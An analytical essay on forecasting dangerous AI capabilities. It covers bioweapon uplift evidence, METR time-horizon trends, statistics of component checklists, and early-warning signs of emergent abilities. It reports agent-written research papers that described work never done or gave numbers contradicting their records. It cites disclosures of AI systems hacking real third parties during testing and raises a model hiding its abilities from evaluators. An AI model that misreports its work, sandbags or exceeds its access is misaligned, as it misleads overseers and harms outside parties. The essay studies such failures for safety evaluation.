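Making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2014 that a lack of such knowledge had held back even well-funded weapons programmes. Many people have since argued from this that a language model could not help a novice much.

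The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model trained on text can't have practical laboratory knowledge because text leaves it out, much as earlier researchers thought text left out common sense. The second is that even good advice is not enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, is relevant to the first claim. It asks how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories, a skill experts usually learn through experience. OpenAI's model o3 outscored most of the virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions from their own specialities.

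The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on the virology test. The typical answer was 2030 or later, but o3 reached that level in 2025. The forecasts may have been too late partly because people write down more practical knowledge than was assumed.

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A better test of the second claim is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025. Novices attempted laboratory tasks over several weeks, one group with language models and the internet and the other with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The group with language models did slightly better on most individual tasks.

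The trial makes it unlikely that those models provide a very large benefit, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. Novices may do badly because they don't know what to ask, a problem that better models or more practice with them could reduce.

AI companies have not relied on the barrier. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make such weapons.

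I would therefore split the item in two. Practical knowledge that a model can express in words co-emerged, at least as far as a written test can show. It is undecided whether a novice also needs hands-on experience, but the trial gives some support to the view that they do.

### AI research and the gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Its authors also published a timelines forecast. They estimated when models would do as well as the best people on a set of short research engineering tasks, and then how much longer it would take to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and the work of an AI company's best programmers. They listed these gaps:

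- completing tasks that take people a long time
- handling large, complex codebases
- working without feedback from outside
- managing several related projects at once
- learning skills specific to leading AI companies
- working cheaply and quickly enough
- anything the forecasters had not thought of

METR measures progress on the first gap with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with answers that METR could check.

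The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

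A constant doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

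In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already seemed much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

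Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. Ordinary research often lacks the clear instructions and definite end that benchmark tasks have.

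### Weak judgment and faster research

The tasks used to test models seem to differ from real research more in feedback than in length. METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work provides little quick feedback for training, since a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

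AI nevertheless seems to have made research much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

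Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's figures, but the low end of its range is not.

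Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried a different approach. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

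Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam thinks AI is far behind it. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of progress and Naam is comparing the length of real tasks that AI can complete alone. A company can speed up its research by giving AI many short tasks and leaving the decisions to people. Faster research therefore didn't require the models to have judgment, and it doesn't show that AI could do the research without people.

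| Gap | State in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Largely closed for checkable tasks, undecided for ordinary research | METR measured up to 27 hours, but horizons inside companies are much shorter |
| Complex codebases | Partly closed, on weak evidence | Anthropic's staff add far more code, which may be longer or worse |
| Working without outside feedback | Still open, though bypassed for faster research | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
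| Several projects at once | Undecided | METR's published results do not isolate it |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | Undecided | Much of the relevant evidence is secret |
| Low cost and high speed | Undecided | Time horizons measure neither |
| Gaps the forecasters had not thought of | Undecided | The item is too vague to test |

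## Whether the record supports forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Forecasters who think a dangerous capability is years away, and developers who call a model safe, often point to something that models still lack. The history of Go, Dota 2 and the other solved tasks suggests an argument against this reasoning:

1. Systems often did a task without anyone building the components that experts had listed.
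2. Dangerous capabilities resemble those tasks in the relevant ways.
3. So a missing component is weak evidence of safety.

The record supports the claim about building, since at least two thirds of the build-first claims about the five tasks failed. But the conclusion is about what a system lacks, and a component that co-emerges can still be necessary. Suppose an attack requires long-term planning, and planning appears by itself once models are large enough. Nobody will have to build planning, but a model that can't plan yet still can't carry out the attack.

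The record therefore counts more against forecasts than against claims about existing models. A forecast about the models of 2029 can be wrong because missing components emerge by then or because they turn out to be unnecessary. A developer who argues that today's model can't do something only has to consider the second possibility, as long as the developer reassesses each new model.

The record is also stronger evidence against lists of methods than against lists of abilities, and lists of dangerous capabilities mostly name abilities, such as deception and planning. The record leaves out unsolved tasks, so even its failure rate for lists of abilities probably overstates the chance that such a list would be wrong about a new task.

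### Whether harmful tasks resemble the solved ones

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the field generalises too freely from its successes. They describe its "central dogma" as the idea that a new kind of problem can be solved with new training examples alone, because the same general methods will work. In their view, this ignores large differences between recognising what is in an image, making judgments, and predicting social outcomes such as who will commit a crime. They report that complex methods hardly beat simple statistical formulas at social prediction.

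Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Sutton's examples of the bitter lesson, such as chess and Go, come from narrow domains with clear right answers. In car financing, by contrast, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their system should predict. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to researchers who heard for decades that neural networks couldn't do this or that, proved the doubters wrong, and now tend to dismiss any new doubt as another mistake. This is a fair warning about the argument from the record, because a long list of past errors by sceptics doesn't refute a sceptic who is talking about a different kind of task.

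Language is a difficult case for this objection. The essay treats the language tasks that deep learning had mastered as narrow, but a reader commented that language as a whole is nothing like chess or Go. I think the reader was right, and language models have since become fluent across most of it. They did so because pre-training replaces an open-ended task with predicting the next token, which has a right answer at every step. Progress on a task may therefore depend on whether developers can find a checkable substitute for it, even if the task itself is messy.

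*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which developers find harder to use when nobody can quickly check the result. Most of the solved tasks were easy to check, since a game has a winner and a laboratory can measure a protein. An open-ended harmful task would resemble them only weakly.

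Some harmful tasks, however, are just as easy to check. An exploit, a program that uses a weakness in software, either gets into the system or doesn't. Someone with a copy of the target can try many versions and quickly find out which work, much as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, mentions disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked real third parties during testing. The disclosures don't settle how much skill these attacks took.

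By this standard, the harmful tasks discussed earlier differ a great deal. The ratings here are my own and rough.

| Harmful task | How someone could check success | Resemblance to the solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software | Run the exploit on a copy of the target | Strong |
| Improving AI systems | Measure the new system's performance, though the value of a research direction may take months to show | Strong for engineering, weak for choosing directions |
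| Persuading individuals | Survey people before and after a conversation | Moderate |
| Developing biological weapons | Slow and costly laboratory work | Weak |
| Gaining political influence | Wait for an outcome that has many other causes | Weak |

If political strategy is unlike Go, the history of Go is not evidence for or against a list of what political strategy requires. A developer who relies on the list still needs evidence that the item its model lacks is necessary. Attackers can also handle the open-ended parts of an attack themselves.

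Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat the chasm as a reason to relax. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They want society to become better at withstanding misuse, whatever developers do to the models.

### From six components to one probability

A forecast can depend heavily on assumptions that a checklist leaves out. In an invented example, an expert lists six components of an attack and gives each a 60% chance of existing within five years. If the attack needs all six and their chances are independent, the chance that all six will exist by then is 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or 4.7%.

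Now suppose that each component has only an even chance of being needed. A component stops the attack only if it is both needed and missing, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that none of the six stops it is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. In general, with *k* components that each have a probability *n* of being needed and *p* of existing, the chance is

(1 − *n*(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

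The components may also share a cause. If a larger training run would produce all six and nothing else would produce any of them, then either all six will arrive or none will. The chance of having what the attack needs is then 60%, even if it needs all six.

| Assumption | Chance that nothing on the list stops the attack |
|---|---|
| All six needed, and independent | 4.7% |
| Each needed with a probability of one half, and independent | 26% |
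| One cause brings all six | 60% |

The expert's opinion of each component is the same in every row. About a third of the necessity claims with a clear verdict in the record still stand, and setting *n* to one third would give 42%. It would be a mistake to use one third in a real forecast, because of the selection effects. But simply multiplying the six probabilities amounts to setting *n* to 1, which fits the record much worse.

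Corrections can also lower the estimate. Experts' lists have usually left things out, and an attack may depend on something nobody thought of. If there were two unlisted requirements, each also 60% likely to be met and independent of the rest, the estimate would fall from 26% to 9%.

### What a failed test of one component shows

In another invented example, evaluators think there is a 20% risk that a model can carry out a certain attack, and they test it for one component the attack is supposed to require. Models capable of the attack fail this test 30% of the time, and incapable models fail it 90% of the time.

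Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable, and 60 of those fail. Of the 800 incapable models, 720 fail. Capable models account for 60 of the 780 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable from 20% to about 8%.

This is useful evidence, but an 8% risk remains, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the attack would do. The 8% figure also depends heavily on how often capable systems fail the component test. If they failed it 60% of the time, the risk after a failure would be 14%. Evaluators could estimate this failure rate for harmless tasks by giving the test to systems that can already do the whole task. Without such figures, readers of a checklist are left to assume that capable systems never fail.

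AI models sometimes fail at very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across four related prompts. Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so someone who tests planning with pictures may mistake a vision error for a planning error.

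Those five models also got at least one answer right in every group of four. This may matter more than the average for an attacker who can try again without consequence, because one working exploit is enough. An attack that alerts the victim at the first mistake would require much more consistency.

A second failed test could lower the estimated risk in the example from 8% to below 3%, but only if the two failures are independent. If the model failed both tests because the evaluators gave it no tools, or because it was hiding its abilities, the second failure lowers the estimate very little. A long list of failed items can therefore be much weaker evidence of low risk than it appears.

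### When a system passes every item

In the same example, 140 capable models and 80 incapable ones pass the test. A pass therefore raises the estimated risk to 64%, more than three times the original figure, but over a third of the models that pass are incapable. Passing several tests would raise the estimate further but would not prove that a model is dangerous, because the list may be incomplete, or the model may have every ability on it and fail to combine them.

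Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

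The agent completed all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the researchers' own, but they scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both times it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the researchers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

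An evaluator might have ticked every item on a list of engineering skills, but the agent lacked the judgment to see that a result was not good enough and the willingness to start again.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, but newer models have since replaced both models in the study.

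Treating a full set of passes as proof also has drawbacks, since a developer might hold back a useful model or put its effort into the wrong safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The dilemma is real, but precautions don't require proof. For an attack that could kill many people, a 64% risk is more than enough reason to act, and perhaps an 8% risk is too.

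### Testing the whole task

The most direct alternative to a checklist is to give the system the whole task, which safety cases for cyberattacks approximate with practice exercises.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do one part of AI research, inventing a new method. They chose a technique that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the recent paper describing it to find something equally good. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result covers only one technique, and others might be easier or harder for AI to match.

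In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. A further check found that 114 were unreliable, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Someone who read only the finished papers could easily have overestimated the agents.

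Whole tasks are harder to test when they are dangerous. Evaluators can run an exploit on an isolated copy of a system, but they can't ask a model to help make a real biological weapon. They have to use a harmless substitute and again assume that it requires the same abilities as the real task. A whole-task test also measures only the model being tested, so one model's failure is little help in forecasting what next year's models will do.

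### Extrapolating trends

A forecaster can estimate the capabilities of next year's models by measuring a series of past ones. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it calculates time horizons. It first estimates how long an expert would take to complete each task. It then fits a curve for each AI system that relates task length to the chance of success, and reads the time horizon from the curve.

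If the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported held for another year, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

Growth is so fast that even a large error in the starting point shifts the forecast date only modestly. At METR's doubling time, the possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found would shift the date at which models reach any given task length by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time would matter more. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

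The larger doubt is whether the trend applies to real work. If real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, the 33-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal figure would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If so, the delay is getting longer, and forecasters can't correct for it with a fixed number of months.

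Forecasting danger from a trend also requires a threshold. Someone has to decide that an attack resembles, say, a 200-hour programming task, and that decision involves much of the same guesswork as writing a checklist.

### Ability profiles

Some researchers measure how much of an ability a system has and how much of it a task demands, rather than marking the ability as present or missing, as a checklist does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one such method, based on 18 scoring guides, 15 language models and 63 tasks. The method predicted whether a model would get a particular question right, and it outperformed other approaches especially when the questions came from new tasks or benchmarks.

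Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the idea to jobs in August 2026. Their study had four steps:

1. Two language models rated 19,535 test questions for how much they demanded of abilities such as planning and factual memory, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Six AI systems from Google and OpenAI answered the questions, and a statistical model inferred each system's abilities from its right and wrong answers.
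3. In a survey, 410 employees chose the most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the abilities that each activity relied on most.
4. The researchers combined the abilities and the points into a score for how well each system suits each activity.

The statistical model in the second step turns the main dispute about checklists into a number. For each ability *k* that a question demands, let the margin *m*<sub>*k*</sub> be the system's level minus the level demanded. The model combines the *K* margins into

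*z* = α − (1/τ) × log((1/*K*) × Σ *e*<sup>−τ*m*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>),

where α is a constant, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). When τ is close to 0, *z* depends on the average of the margins, so a strength can make up for a weakness. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts, which is what people assume when they say that a task requires every item on a list.

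The difference can be large. When α is 0, a system with a margin of 3 on one ability and −3 on another has a 50% chance of success if strengths make up for weaknesses, a 5% chance if only the weakest ability counts, and a 9% chance if τ is 1.

Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 based on a simulation in which they invented 20 systems with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered them. At that setting, the correlation between the true and estimated levels averaged 0.84. But they generated and analysed the simulated answers with the same assumptions, so the simulation can't show how abilities combine in real tasks. The study therefore doesn't settle how far real systems can make up for a missing ability.

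All six systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the others in planning and got the highest suitability score for each of the 18 activities.

Prunty and colleagues state that these scores compare systems and do not give the probability that a system will succeed. The employees rated how important an ability is to their work, not how much of it the work demands. They also rated what a person needs. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, while an AI system may write the same code by matching patterns. The survey can thus have the same flaw as the old checklists, in which experts described how people do a task.

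The study's test questions were almost all text, and the systems had no tools. Tools can supply abilities that a model lacks, as when a separate program keeps track of objects for it. The study also didn't cover any dangerous tasks. To use the method to forecast cyberattack abilities, evaluators would have to rate practice attacks by the abilities they require, predict which attacks each model can carry out, and then let the models try them. If models kept succeeding at attacks that were supposed to be beyond them, evaluators would learn that the list of required abilities was wrong before relying on it.

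### Scored forecasts of when an ability appears

Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries were meant to give early warning of new abilities, but nobody has measured how early the warnings would come or how often they would be false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) compares unscored warning signs to "weather lore" and tests one properly.

Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "pen" followed "box" before, the network predicts "pen" when "box" appears again. Earlier research had found that a part of the network that attends to the previous token forms before induction does. Howe's rule issues a warning when a measure of this part reaches 0.10.

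Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training time, and the networks acquired the ability in almost exactly the order in which their alarms came. An alarm based on prediction error matched the order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, so it was mostly detecting induction as it arrived.

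Howe used half of the networks to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and the range was right for all 15 of the others. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. It was right for 10 out of 10 with a wider design and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

The most useful part of the design is a set of networks that could never acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Such networks are needed to measure how often the rule raises false alarms, and it raised none on these.

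Howe next built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for reasons other than induction. The component now formed in all ten networks that could not acquire induction, so all ten alarms were false. Because the right answer was known here, the result shows that the component alone does not prove the ability. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign of copying in the network's behaviour.

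The fixed gap of 975 steps did not hold in further tests either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, however, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 10,000, this ratio predicts induction at around step 11,900, with a forecast range of 11,100 to 13,600. Howe tested this proportional forecast on five new networks with another learning rate, and it was right for all five.

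It is unknown whether this kind of forecasting works for the largest models. The study forecasts one simple ability in tiny networks, and the forecast depends on knowing which component comes first. Nobody knows that for most dangerous capabilities. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of similar runs to calibrate a forecast on. In three families of public language models, the component appeared before induction, but these models offer too few comparable runs to test the timing.

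Changes in training methods are a further problem, because AI companies change their methods often. In separate experiments on other small networks, the monitor that best avoided false alarms typically gave 10,400 steps of warning under familiar conditions, but its warning time fell sharply when Howe changed the training.

Developers could still adapt the idea of the blocked networks by training small models without the data that a worrying ability depends on, then checking which of its supposed warning signs appear anyway. An expert's checklist would be a reasonable source of signs to test.
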